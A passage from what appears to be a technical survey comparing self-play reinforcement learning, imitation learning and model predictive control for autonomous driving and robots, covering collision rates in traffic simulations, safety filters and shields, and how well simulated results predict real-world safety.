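Training can also include more places and starting positions. Cornelisse and colleagues trained self-play policies for 20 billion steps on different numbers of "maps", which are road layouts and starting positions taken from nine-second Waymo recordings. They tested each policy ten times on each of 200 difficult scenes. The table gives at-fault collision rates for policies trained with and without 30 minutes of human demonstrations.

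| Training maps | IDM traffic, no demonstrations | IDM traffic, 30 minutes | Replayed humans, no demonstrations | Replayed humans, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 46.2% | 34.6% |
| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 29.9% | 18.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | 4.4% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 3.5% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the first thousand maps. Without demonstrations, the rate in IDM traffic fell from 42.8% to 5.8%, and then to 3.8% with 50,000 maps. The small rise between 10,000 and 50,000 maps could easily be due to chance, especially since the paper's standard error of 0.4 percentage points treats the ten runs of each scene as independent.

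To use the demonstrations, the researchers first trained a behaviour-cloning policy $\tau$ on them. They then trained a new policy $\pi_\theta$ by self-play, with a penalty for acting differently from the clone:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.075.
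$$

The first term is the usual PPO loss. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ for an observation $o$, averaged over the situations the new policy encounters. If passing on the left and passing on the right earn the same reward, the penalty favours the side humans use. *SPACeR* (2025) also ties self-play to human driving, but uses a large model trained on far more human driving data.

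The clone by itself, trained on 30 minutes of data, completed only 37% of ordinary scenes without colliding or leaving the road. Most of the skill therefore came from self-play, and the clone mainly made the driving more human-like. Policies trained with the penalty kept larger gaps and waited at junctions more often.

With 50,000 maps, adding half an hour of demonstrations reduced the at-fault rate in replayed human traffic from 4.9% to 2.6%. In IDM traffic, the rate fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, a difference too small to be certain. It was 3.6% with three hours of demonstrations and 2.2% with thirty. A smaller benefit in IDM traffic is plausible because a policy learns human habits from human demonstrations, and IDM vehicles don't share all of those habits.

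On 10,000 ordinary scenes with replayed humans, the demonstrations reduced at-fault collisions from 2.1% to 0.7%. They also seem to have made the remaining collisions less severe, since the largest change in velocity at impact was 14.8 m/s without demonstrations and 7.4 m/s with them. The difference in the average change is less certain because the paper's figures for the policy without demonstrations conflict. The paper reports an average of 2.1 m/s, but the shares of collisions it reports above 1, 5 and 15 mph imply an average of at least 2.6 m/s.

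Cornelisse and colleagues also trained policies in replayed human traffic instead of in self-play. Those policies had an at-fault rate of 0.2 to 0.3% in replayed traffic, but 0.8 to 1.2% among copies of themselves. So policies trained in recorded human traffic also do worse when the surrounding traffic differs from what they trained with.

This study and that of Distelzweig and colleagues used the same simulator, and both found at-fault collision rates near 4% for self-play without demonstrations in IDM traffic. In replayed human traffic, however, this study found a rate of 4.9%, while Distelzweig and colleagues found 21.2%. Different rules for assigning fault can't fully explain the gap, because this study's total collision rate, regardless of fault, was only 8.7%. The scenes, training details and simulated vehicle dynamics also differed, so neither figure is a general estimate for self-play.

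### Habits that only work among copies

Collision rates don't show which traffic rules a policy has learned. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) examined this in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, using policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. As in Gigaflow, every vehicle had its own random reward weights during training. In Waymax's IDM traffic, their two policies still collided in 2.2% and 4.3% of scenarios, compared with 0.43% for Gigaflow. Varied rewards alone are therefore not enough to match Gigaflow's collision rate, although these policies also had much smaller networks and far less training.

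The policy exploited the reward most clearly at traffic lights. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. The policy sometimes steered into the oncoming lane, drove round the end of the line and entered the junction without a penalty. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected in the CARLA simulator. Most of the others were counted because CARLA used a broader definition, which also penalised cars that had crossed the line before the light turned red.

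The policy also disobeyed many stop signs, which is unsurprising because its reward had no term for stopping at them. In 62% of the 117 violations reviewed, there was no other vehicle it had to yield to. In 24%, it yielded but stopped before or after the proper place. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

The researchers then placed two copies on a collision course at a junction or roundabout, one on the main road and the other behind a stop line. The copies did not collide in any of the 63 scenarios, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them, even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines, only one outcome changed. The copies had evidently learned to negotiate using cues such as position and speed rather than priority. A human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, so the same behaviour could cause a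 crash that tests among copies would not reveal.

Similar problems appeared in CARLA. The policy would pull out to overtake while another vehicle approached, and both would brake and then stay blocked. Two of its 15 collisions with vehicles happened because it failed to yield at a four-way stop. Sisask and colleagues conclude that it relied too much on the cooperation of others. Data from training support the idea that avoiding a crash depends on both drivers. At least one vehicle had a collision weight below 0.1 in 49% of collisions, although such vehicles were in only about 19% of pairs. The other vehicle's weight made little difference.

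Pedestrians followed fixed paths, so they could not cooperate in the same way. When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the policy stopped in 39% of 64 scenarios. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the policy drove across in front of them in 15%. The collision rate would not include these cases unless the car hit someone.

### What a benchmark must vary

A benchmark should include both replayed vehicles, which don't make room for other cars, and IDM vehicles, which do. Neither is a good substitute for human drivers. On a realism scale where recorded human driving scores 0.80, Distelzweig and colleagues measured 0.74 for SMART traffic, 0.67 for IDM and 0.64 for their simple-reward PPO policy.

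The traffic should also vary in driving style, with some vehicles insisting on going first, even without right of way, and others hesitating. Extra caution doesn't always make traffic safer. When Distelzweig and colleagues tested their reward-conditioned policy as the planner, it collided slightly more often in its cautious setting than in its normal one, which they attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. The test should also include pedestrians, traffic lights and priority signs, and separately count violations that don't lead to a crash.

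At least one traffic model in the test should be new to every planner, including planners that use a traffic model only for forecasting. None of these three studies includes a standard MPC, but an MPC that forecasts with IDM would predict IDM traffic accurately and other traffic less accurately.

Researchers should run every planner on the same scenes in each kind of traffic and report the rates separately. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, the average at-fault collision rate across all eight kinds of traffic was 5.5% for the self-play planner and 8.2% for SMART. The self-play planner looks safer on average, but it caused more than twice as many collisions as SMART in replayed human traffic.

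## Do safety filters and combined controllers remove the difference?

Engineers can also combine learning with predictive control. A safety filter checks a policy's actions against a model, a shield switches to a backup controller when a check fails, and a neural network can learn to imitate an MPC. With an exact model and a reliable backup, a filter can prevent constraint violations however the policy was trained. Two combinations tested in simulated traffic had no such backup. They had fewer collisions than either of their parts in most tests, but still failed in at least about a fifth of runs.

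### A filter that changes the action as little as possible

Suppose a policy proposes the action $u^{\mathrm{prop}}$. A *predictive safety filter* keeps the constraints of the MPC problem but replaces its cost with the size of the correction:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\quad & \lVert u_0 - u^{\mathrm{prop}} \rVert^2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \hat{x}_0 = x_t,\quad \hat{x}_{i+1} = \hat{f}(\hat{x}_i, u_i),\quad g(\hat{x}_i,u_i)\le 0,\quad \hat{x}_N \in S_f.
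\end{aligned}
$$

The car executes only $u_0$. The remaining actions prove that a safe continuation exists, and the policy can propose something else at the next step.

For example, a car travels at 20 m/s towards a wall 27 metres ahead. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² and gets a new action every 0.1 seconds. The policy proposes to accelerate at 4 m/s². The car would then need about 28 metres to stop, including the distance covered during that step, so the filter cannot allow that action. Coasting for one step and then braking takes exactly 27 metres, so the filter changes the acceleration to zero, which is the smallest correction that lets the car stop in time.

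Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a filter that avoids searching over whole plans. It relies on a fixed *backup policy*, which steers the system into a small *base set* where a simple controller can keep it indefinitely. At every step, the filter simulates the backup policy from the current state. It then calculates how the proposed action would shift the simulated path, and limits how fast the safety margins along that path may shrink:

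$$
\frac{dm_i}{dt} + \alpha\, m_i \ge 0,
$$

where $m_i$ is the predicted distance to the limit at moment $i$ of the backup path. With $\alpha = 4$ per second, a margin of one metre may shrink at up to 4 m/s, and a margin of ten centimetres at up to 0.4 m/s. A similar condition ensures that the path still ends in the base set. If the action enters the model's equations linearly, these conditions are linear too, and the filter only has to solve a small quadratic programme.

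The guarantee assumes that the model matches the true dynamics and that the system starts in a state from which the backup policy can reach the base set in time. It also assumes that the base set is invariant and that the controller updates often enough to keep the system safe between checks. The backup policy needs no separate safety proof outside the base set, because the filter simulates it at every step, so engineers can train it by reinforcement learning, as Yun and colleagues did.

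Whichever method trained the policy, a safety filter with a wrong model can brake too late, as the MPC did before the hairpin in the earlier example.

### A shield that switches to a backup

A switching shield simulates the proposed action for one step, followed by the backup policy. If this path reaches the base set without a violation, the car executes the action. Otherwise, it follows the backup policy. In the example, the shield would reject the acceleration and brake at 8 m/s², although coasting would also have been safe.

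The safety argument works one step at a time. Suppose the last check confirmed that the backup can bring the car to safety from its current state. If the new action passes the check, the backup can also bring the car to safety from the next state. If the action fails, the car follows the backup path that the last check confirmed. Like the filter, this argument requires an exact model, a recoverable starting state and an invariant base set. The backup must also behave in use exactly as it did in the simulation.

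### The worst of ten training seeds

Yun and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulated vehicle that had to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of its lane. The vehicle was rewarded for following a winding path that swung out to 2.5 metres, so perfect tracking would have broken the limit. Their own method, PS2-RL, trains the policy with the filter in place. They trained each method from ten seeds and tested every policy in 1,000 episodes. The tracking errors are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

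| Method | Protection in use | Safe episodes, all seeds | Safe episodes, worst seed | Sideways tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, penalty of 1 per violation | None | 1.8% | 0% | 0.53 m |
| SAC, penalty of 1,000 per violation | None | 100% | 100% | 1.11 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | None | 30.0% | 0% | 0.52 m |
| CPO | None | 64.2% | 0% | 2.51 m |
| CBF-RL | Filter with a precomputed safe set | 100% | 100% | 1.75 m |
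| Model predictive shielding (MPS) | Switching shield | 97.8% | 96.8% | 0.68 m |
| PS2-RL, hand-designed backup | Filter | 100% | 100% | 0.97 m |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | Filter | 100% | 100% | 0.53 m |

SAC-Lagrangian automatically adjusts its penalty for constraint violations, and its limit on violations was set to zero. Even so, the policy from its worst training seed left the safe region in every episode. Anyone who trains only one policy and deploys it could get one that unsafe. On a second task, in which a drone flew a loop under a three-metre ceiling, 58.6% of SAC-Lagrangian's episodes were safe overall, but none were safe with its worst seed.

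Plain SAC with the large penalty reached 100% safety on the lane task without a filter, matching the filtered methods, and its worst seed on the drone task was safe in 99.8% of episodes. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1,000 changed SAC from almost never safe to always safe, but doubled its tracking error. PS2-RL with a learned backup was as safe as SAC with the large penalty and tracked the path as closely as SAC with the small one. Unlike SAC, it also has a safety proof.

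The choice of backup affected performance more than safety. The learned backup could recover from 33% of the states in the region tested, compared with 23% for the hand-designed one. With the learned backup, the filter could therefore let the vehicle get closer to the edge, which nearly halved the tracking error.

If the conditions of the argument above had held, the switching shield would have had no violations. Yun and colleagues suggest that rapid switching between the policy and the backup near the edge of the lane caused them. The starting states may also have contributed, because the researchers kept only those from which the PS2-RL backup could recover, and the shield's own backup may not have been able to recover from all of them. On the drone task, the shield had no violations, but its average position error was more than three times that of PS2-RL.

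Both tasks used the exact equations the filter used, without disturbances. The 100% scores confirm that the method works as the theory predicts under these conditions. They don't measure how much model error the filter could tolerate.

### What a perfect shield costs

A shield can prevent violations and still make a controller worse at its task. *Approximating Safety Feedback Without a Safety Oracle via Model Predictive Control* measured this with the oracle mentioned earlier, which always correctly identifies whether an action is safe. If the oracle rejects an action, the shield gets another one from the policy, and after a fixed number of rejections it ends the episode. The study also tested a shield without an oracle, which uses a sampling-based MPC to search for a way back from the new state to the previous one. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with violations counted during training.

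| | Navigation: violations | Navigation: final reward | Cart-pole: violations | Cart-pole: final reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4.6% | 959 | 77.3% | 542 |
| PPO with oracle shield | 0.0% | 782 | 0.0% | 538 |
| PPO with return-path shield | 0.0% | 843 | 0.0% | 534 |

The oracle shield reduced reward by 18% in navigation and by almost nothing on the cart-pole. Episodes that ended early could explain much of the loss in navigation. A robot earns 1,000 points for reaching its goal, so average reward would drop by about 177 points if roughly one more run in six ended before the robot got there. The difference between the two shields could be due to chance, given the spread across seeds.

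In these experiments, neither shield handed control to a backup. The return-path search produces plans that could serve as one, but the shield ended the episode after too many rejections. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real moving robot needs an action that brings it to safety. A low violation rate can also come with many aborted runs, so researchers should report the two together.

The return-path shield also relies on the unusual assumption that a system can never leave an unsafe state. Under that assumption, a new state must be safe if the robot can return from it to its previous state. This holds for the sinkhole in the navigation task but not for a speed limit, because a car can exceed the limit and then slow down. The search for a return path also accepts one that ends close to the previous state, within a set tolerance. In a test with 300,000 short random runs, a strict tolerance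 made the shield reject many safe actions, and doubling it reduced the shield's disagreements with the oracle from 264,064 to 27,974. The shield approved no unsafe actions at either setting.

### A network that imitates an MPC

A network trained to imitate an MPC does not automatically have the MPC's guarantee, because it only approximates the MPC's actions. The errors can be large where the MPC has several equally good solutions, because cloning trains the network to average them.

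Milios and colleagues show with a simple example that this happens even when the network is large enough and the data are plentiful. The next state is $x^2-u^2$, and the aim is to make it zero. From $x = 0.5$, the actions $u = 0.5$ and $u = -0.5$ both achieve this exactly. If the solver returns each of them half the time, a network trained with squared error learns their average, which is zero, and more data only bring its output closer to that average. Applying $u = 0$ gives a next state of 0.25.

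Their corrected training has two stages. A first network learns the MPC's *value function* $V$, the lowest total cost that the MPC expects from a given state, including penalties for violations. A second network, the policy, then learns to minimise

$$
L(x) = \ell\big(x,\pi(x)\big) + V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big),
$$

where $\ell$ is the cost of the current step. The policy no longer has to match a recorded action. In the example, either 0.5 or −0.5 gives a low loss and their average gives a higher one, so the network settles on one of the two good answers.

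In the obstacle test described earlier, the corrected training reduced the number of violating steps from 861 with cloning to 108. The study doesn't count violations by the full MPC, so it doesn't show how close the network comes to the MPC's safety. The study's reference controller planned only one step ahead and used the learned value function for everything after that. The network took 3.8 microseconds per action, compared with 2.5 milliseconds for the reference controller.

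In theory, the corrected training keeps the system stable if the MPC itself stabilises it, the network never drives it into a state where the MPC problem has no solution, and the errors in the value function and the policy stay within known bounds. The system's deviation grows with those errors. There is no separate backup controller to take over if an error exceeds its bound.

### Learned guidance for an MPC in traffic

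Learning can also guide an MPC that makes the final decision. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach to address poor local optima. To solve the driving problem quickly, the MPC simplifies it around its previous plan. If that plan keeps the car behind a slow lorry, the solver considers only small changes to it and may never find the overtaking manoeuvre. In SRMPC, a policy trained by constrained reinforcement learning generates a path in simulation, and the MPC builds its plan around that path but doesn't have to follow it.

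The researchers ran 1,000 episodes per controller on a simulated three-lane motorway. In light traffic, 21.5% of SRMPC's episodes ended in a collision or a departure from the road, compared with 30.8% for the policy alone and 62.5% for the MPC alone. In dense traffic, the failure rates were 35.3% for SRMPC, 54.0% for the policy and 78.8% for the MPC. SRMPC's average speed in light traffic was slightly higher than that of the policy or the MPC, so slower driving doesn't explain its lower failure rate there.

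These gaps are too large to be due to chance in the test runs, but the failure rates are extremely high for a motorway. The MPC's collision constraints were soft, meaning the solver could violate them with a penalty, so neither the MPC nor the combination was guaranteed to avoid collisions. Part of the improvement may also come from extra information, because the policy's path came from running the test simulator forward, including its traffic, and the plain MPC had no such preview. Fischer and colleagues did not measure how much computing time this preview adds.

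In *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026) tested a different division of control on a car crossing a junction without traffic lights. A PPO policy chose a target speed ten times per second, and an MPC steered and accelerated to follow it. They compared this combination with the MPC at a fixed target speed and with PPO in full control. They trained the combined system only in the heaviest traffic at the junction, but also tested it on a motorway merge. The table gives collision rates from 1,000 episodes per cell, with success rates in brackets.

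| | MPC | PPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, light traffic | 10.5% (89.4%) | 5.9% (83.4%) | 5.2% (94.8%) |
| Junction, moderate traffic | 22.3% (77.6%) | 26.1% (73.8%) | 17.2% (82.6%) |
| Junction, heavy traffic | 36.4% (62.8%) | 42.1% (53.3%) | 32.2% (67.3%) |
| Merge, light or moderate traffic | 0% (100%) | 0% (0%) | 0% (100%) |
| Merge, heavy traffic | 12.2% (87.8%) | 0% (0%) | 16.7% (83.3%) |

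Over all the junction tests, the combined controller collided in 18.2% of episodes and the MPC in 23.1%, a relative reduction of 21%. The difference in heavy traffic was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). PPO and the MPC had similar collision rates overall, but PPO collided less often in light traffic and more often in the other two conditions. On the merge, PPO had no collisions because it drove off the road within the first few steps of every episode.

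On the heavy merge, the MPC collided more often with guidance from the learned policy than without it (p < 0.01). Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the policy's speed choices, learned at the junction, disrupted the MPC's timing. In the combined controller, the MPC still kept the car on the road in every run, which PPO alone did not do.

The MPC in this study had limits on steering and acceleration but no constraint against collisions. Instead, a hand-written rule made it brake if the time to collision became too short, calculated as if every other vehicle would keep its speed and direction. The paper describes the plain MPC as overly cautious, but at the junction it usually failed by hitting another car. Only 0.3% of its episodes there ended in neither success nor a collision. Some of the collisions were unavoidable, because the researchers had deliberately created conflicts and the other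 vehicles did not try to avoid the tested car.

A backup is much harder to design for traffic than for a lane or a ceiling. Stopping may be safe when a car is in its own lane, but stopping in the middle of a junction leaves it in the path of crossing vehicles. An invariant base set would need reliable limits on what other drivers can do, and neither traffic study had such a set.

### Is it fair to compare a filtered policy with an unfiltered one?

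Comparing controllers with their safety filters included is a fair way to choose which complete system to install, provided that the filter's model and backup will also be available in use. It is misleading as a comparison of learning methods, because the filter can determine the safety result by itself. Yun and colleagues showed this in two further tests on the drone. When they added the filter to a policy trained without any safety limit, all 1,000 episodes were safe. When they switched off the filter on a policy that had trained with it, the drone exceeded the ceiling in every episode, by 49 centimetres on average.

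Training with the filter mainly improved performance. The filtered drone's average speed error was 0.63 m/s when its policy had trained with the filter and 1.12 m/s when the filter was added after training. Zero violations by a filtered policy are therefore almost no evidence of how the policy would behave without the filter. This also applies to safe-control-gym's PPO with a safety layer.

Researchers could compare imitation learning, reinforcement learning and MPC fairly by testing each with and without the same filter, using the same model and backup. None of these studies did so. If the filter's model is exact, the filtered versions should all have no violations, and researchers would then compare task success, computing time, and how large and frequent the filter's corrections are. A policy that needs constant correction depends entirely on the filter's model, while one that keeps its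 own distance from the limits has some protection if that model is wrong. Researchers could measure this protection by giving the filter incorrect values for friction or mass and counting violations again.

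## How well does a simulated result predict safety in the real world?

A safety filter with an exact model can prevent every violation in a simulator, but no engineer has an exact model of a car on a real road. A simulated result can support three claims about the real world: which of several policies is safer, how often each will fail, and how they can fail. Evidence for one of these claims may be weak evidence for the others.

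Suppose that engineers test three driving policies in a simulator and then on a test track, with these invented results:

| Policy | Runs failed in simulation | Runs failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% |
| B | 2% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 40% |

The simulator ranks the policies correctly, so an engineer can use it to choose the safest one. But if the engineer can approve any policy with a simulated failure rate of up to 2%, A and B will be approved, even though they fail ten times as often in the real world as the simulator predicted.

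A simulator can predict failure rates accurately and still leave out failures that matter. If the simulated road and the test track are both dry, their results may match perfectly, but neither gives any information about ice. A simulator can also reproduce skids on ice but get their frequency wrong, in which case it is useful for finding faults but not for estimating a crash rate.

In earlier hardware tests, simulated results did not reliably predict either success rates or the ranking of methods. In the drone race, reinforcement learning still outperformed the two original MPC methods, but its success rate fell from 100% in simulation to 85% in real flight. Among the small racing cars, the clone trained on three tracks had one of the best records in simulation but crashed in every real run.

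### Where simulation and reality differ

The table lists five common differences, with the method that each is likely to hurt most.

| Difference | Method most at risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics, such as tyre grip | Reinforcement learning | Over millions of steps, the policy can learn to exploit errors in the simulated physics |
| Sensing, such as glare in a camera | Imitation or reinforcement learning from images | The network may react to details that differ between rendered and real images |
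| Delay | MPC | The solver takes time, and many simulators pause until it finishes |
| Behaviour of other people | Reinforcement learning by self-play | The policy may rely on habits that only its copies share |
| Choice of scenarios | Imitation learning | Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies and recoveries |

These are expectations based on how the methods work, and the details of a design can reverse them. An error in the dynamics can hurt an MPC just as badly if the simulator uses the MPC's own equations, because the simulated test then can't reveal any model mismatch. The engineer can correct such an MPC by entering a measured friction value, while a learned policy may need retraining. An MPC with a learned model can also allow for the model's estimated error, while Schoellig and colleagues list no explicit error estimate for model-free reinforcement learning.

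For imitation learning, how well a simulated result predicts real-world safety depends partly on the source of the demonstrations. Recordings of real driving contain the effects of real tyres and real delays, while simulated demonstrations contain the simulator's errors. Differences in sensing can also make a policy look more dangerous than it is, because a network trained on real photographs may drive badly on rendered images but well on the road.

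A clone can also transfer better than the controller it copies. In *Zero-Shot Policy Transferability for the Control of a Scale Autonomous Vehicle*, Zhang, Caldararu and colleagues (2023) tested an MPC that worked in simulation but did much worse on a real small car. They trained one network to copy this MPC's simulated driving and another to copy a human who drove the simulated car. The training paths were only circles of three sizes and a straight line. Both networks then followed a path of about 34 by 72 metres round a real car park with errors close to those in simulation, even though the simulator did not include the sloping surface or the slack in the steering.

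The researchers ran the same control software on the same type of processor in simulation and on the car, which probably kept the difference in delay between the two small. They measured the distance from the path over five runs per controller and scenario, without obstacles. The MPC's poor result comes from their earlier tests. The study is therefore weak evidence that cloning an MPC generally makes it safer in the real world.

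### Which commands should a policy send?

A policy for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, can command the thrust of each rotor, the total thrust and desired rotation rates, or only a velocity. In the second case, a fast onboard controller measures the actual rotation and adjusts the rotors to correct it. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza (2022), in *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, tested how the choice of command affects transfer from simulation to reality.

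They used reinforcement learning to train ten policies for each type of command to follow given paths, and compared them with two MPC controllers. One test used the same dynamics as training. Another used a more detailed model of the aerodynamics and a 20-millisecond delay. For that test, the policies had trained with random changes to mass, inertia and drag. The table gives the average distance from the path. The simulated columns are for the fastest test path, which may differ from the real racing path.

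| Method and commands | Exact model | Detailed model with delay | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, single rotors | 9.2 cm | Crash | Not flown |
| Reinforcement learning, thrust and rotation | 12.3 cm | 14.9 cm | 53.0 cm |
| Reinforcement learning, velocity | 197.9 cm | 176.7 cm | 200.8 cm |
| MPC, single rotors | 1.2 cm | Crash | Not flown |
| MPC, thrust and rotation | 3.9 cm | 7.5 cm | 20.0 cm |

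Single-rotor commands gave the smallest error within each method with the exact model, but led to crashes in both methods with the detailed model and the delay. For the learned policies, a "crash" means that at least one of the ten crashed. The choice of commands therefore affected safety more than the choice between reinforcement learning and MPC. The real drone had a delay of 60 milliseconds, and Kaufmann and colleagues judged the learned single-rotor policies too sensitive to delay to fly on it. Velocity commands transferred with little change, but they were inaccurate from the start because they don't account for the drone's physical limits.

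The detailed simulator still did not predict a large difference between the two methods. On one of the slower paths, the learned policies and the MPC with thrust-and-rotation commands both had an average error of 2.6 cm in simulation. On the real drone, the errors were 47.8 cm for the learned policies and 14.0 cm for the MPC. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute the larger real errors mainly to effects that the simulator left out, such as falling battery voltage and uneven weight. The MPC also ran at 100 Hz and the learned policies at 50 Hz, so the difference may not be due to the method alone.

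Researchers still use thrust-and-rotation commands for this reason. *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies* (2026) adds a separate calibration for each aircraft to convert the desired thrust into a throttle setting based on the current battery voltage.

### Measuring agreement across policies

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a measure of whether better results in simulation go with better results in reality. If policy $i$ scores $s_i$ in simulation and $r_i$ in reality, their *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC) is the ordinary Pearson correlation over the policies:

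$$
\mathrm{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}}.
$$

A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, and a value near 0 means that knowing the simulated score barely helps to predict the real one.

The researchers made a 3D scan of a room measuring 6.5 by 10 metres and imported it into Habitat, a simulator for indoor robots. They then tested nine navigation policies, all trained by reinforcement learning, in the simulator and on a real wheeled robot, using the same goals and cardboard obstacles. Each policy ran five routes in each of three room layouts, three times per route, for a total of 405 simulated and 405 real runs.

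The simulator's original settings, taken from a public competition, allowed a robot that hit a wall to slide along it. The policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall, so the shortcut failed. Switching off sliding changed the results as follows:

| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for success weighted by path length | 0.603 | 0.875 |
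| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

A single mistake in how the simulator handled collisions had thus removed most of its value for predicting success. The correlation was highest when the simulator added no noise to the robot's movements, even though real movements are noisy. Kadian and colleagues suspect that their noise model did not match the conditions in the room.

The higher correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the settings using the same nine policies and room that they used to measure the correlations. With only nine policies, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.844 is also wide, running from about 0.4 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. The survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that showing a difference between two correlations takes several hundred pairs of real and simulated trials.

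In the invented table at the start of this section, the SRCC is exactly 1, even though every simulated failure rate is ten times too low. A high correlation is also compatible with some policies in the wrong order. *SimFoundry* (2026), a system that builds simulated scenes for robots, therefore also reports the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV):

$$
\mathrm{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\; |r_i-r_j|\;\mathbf{1}[\text{simulation and reality order } i \text{ and } j \text{ differently}].
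$$

If the simulator reverses the ranking of two policies whose real success rates are 80% and 78%, each policy adds 0.02 to the sum, compared with 0.40 if the rates are 80% and 40%. The invented table has an MMRV of 0, the best possible score. Neither measure detects wrong failure rates, so a report should also give the average difference between simulated and real scores.

Newer studies of robot arms show that the correlation between simulated and real performance depends strongly on how closely the simulated test matches the real one. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared image-processing networks inside policies trained on real demonstrations. The correlation was 0.895 when the simulation copied the real tasks, but −0.475 for a general simulated benchmark, where networks that did better tended to do worse on the robots.

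*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) replaced the physics simulator with a *world model*, a network that predicts how a robot's actions will change a scene. For six policies and 90 matched sessions, the correlation was 0.983 and the MMRV was 0.002. The world model received each policy's sequence of actions, apparently as recorded in the real session, so the policy did not have to react to the predicted scenes. If so, the test was open-loop and does not show that the world model could replace the real run for a new policy.

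When a real test of the policies is too dangerous, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) recommends measuring *replay error* instead. The engineer repeats recorded real actions in the simulator and measures how far the simulated movement departs from the recording. This checks the simulator's dynamics along the recorded path, but a new policy may reach states where nobody has checked them.

### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

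Developers can often afford thousands of simulated runs but only a few dozen real ones. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the real runs to correct the simulated average. The testers draw $n$ scenarios at random and run each one both in reality, with result $Y_i$, and in the simulator, with result $f_i$. They draw another $N$ scenarios and only simulate them, with results $f'_j$. The estimate of the real average is

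$$
\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).
$$

The second term, called the *rectifier*, is the average error of the simulator in the paired scenarios.

Suppose that 5% of 10,000 simulated runs fail. In 100 paired scenarios, the simulated car fails in four and the real car in seven, including three where both fail. The rectifier is $0.07-0.04=0.03$, so the corrected failure rate is 8%. Its standard error is about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the 100 real runs alone. Adding the simulated runs therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding 31 real runs would.

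The gain depends on whether failures occur in the same scenarios in simulation and in reality. If the four simulated failures and the seven real ones had no scenario in common, the estimate would still be 8%, but its standard error would be 3.3 points. The testers would then get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. In general, this estimator helps only if the differences $Y_i-f_i$ vary less than the real results themselves.

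Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this idea to two imitation-learning policies on a real robot arm. The arm had to pick up and move toy kitchen objects, and each attempt was scored from 0 to 1. For the first policy, the correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 for the real trials alone. The method needed over 25% fewer real trials to reach the same precision as testing without a simulator.

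For the second policy, the result depended on where the objects started. With all four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59 and the method saved over 20% of the real trials. Without the most difficult position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method saved none. The simulator apparently reproduced the difference between the hard position and the easier ones, but not the small differences among the easier ones. Running more than about 5,000 simulated trials hardly narrowed the interval, because the uncertainty from the 60 real comparisons remained.

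MetaFine (2026), a test framework for delicate manipulation tasks, uses the same estimator with simulated scenes reconstructed from images of the real ones.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, used a related technique, *control variates*, which gives the simulator less weight if it predicts poorly. With $n$ paired and $k$ additional simulated runs, and a correlation of $\rho$ between paired results, the variance of the estimate is

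$$
\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\Big(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\Big)\operatorname{Var}(Y).
$$

If $k$ is very large, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance by 81%, but one of 0.5 reduces it by only 25%. This correlation is across scenarios for a single policy, whereas the SRCC is across policies.

The researchers tested this on real driving recordings and a simulator that reconstructs the recorded scenes. With 138 paired recordings and 781 additional simulations, they could estimate the smallest distance to another vehicle at intersections as precisely as with 807 real recordings. This large gain is plausible because the same driving policy controlled the car in both settings, so the simulated drives probably stayed close to the recorded ones. Simulated and real results might be much less correlated for a new policy that drives differently.

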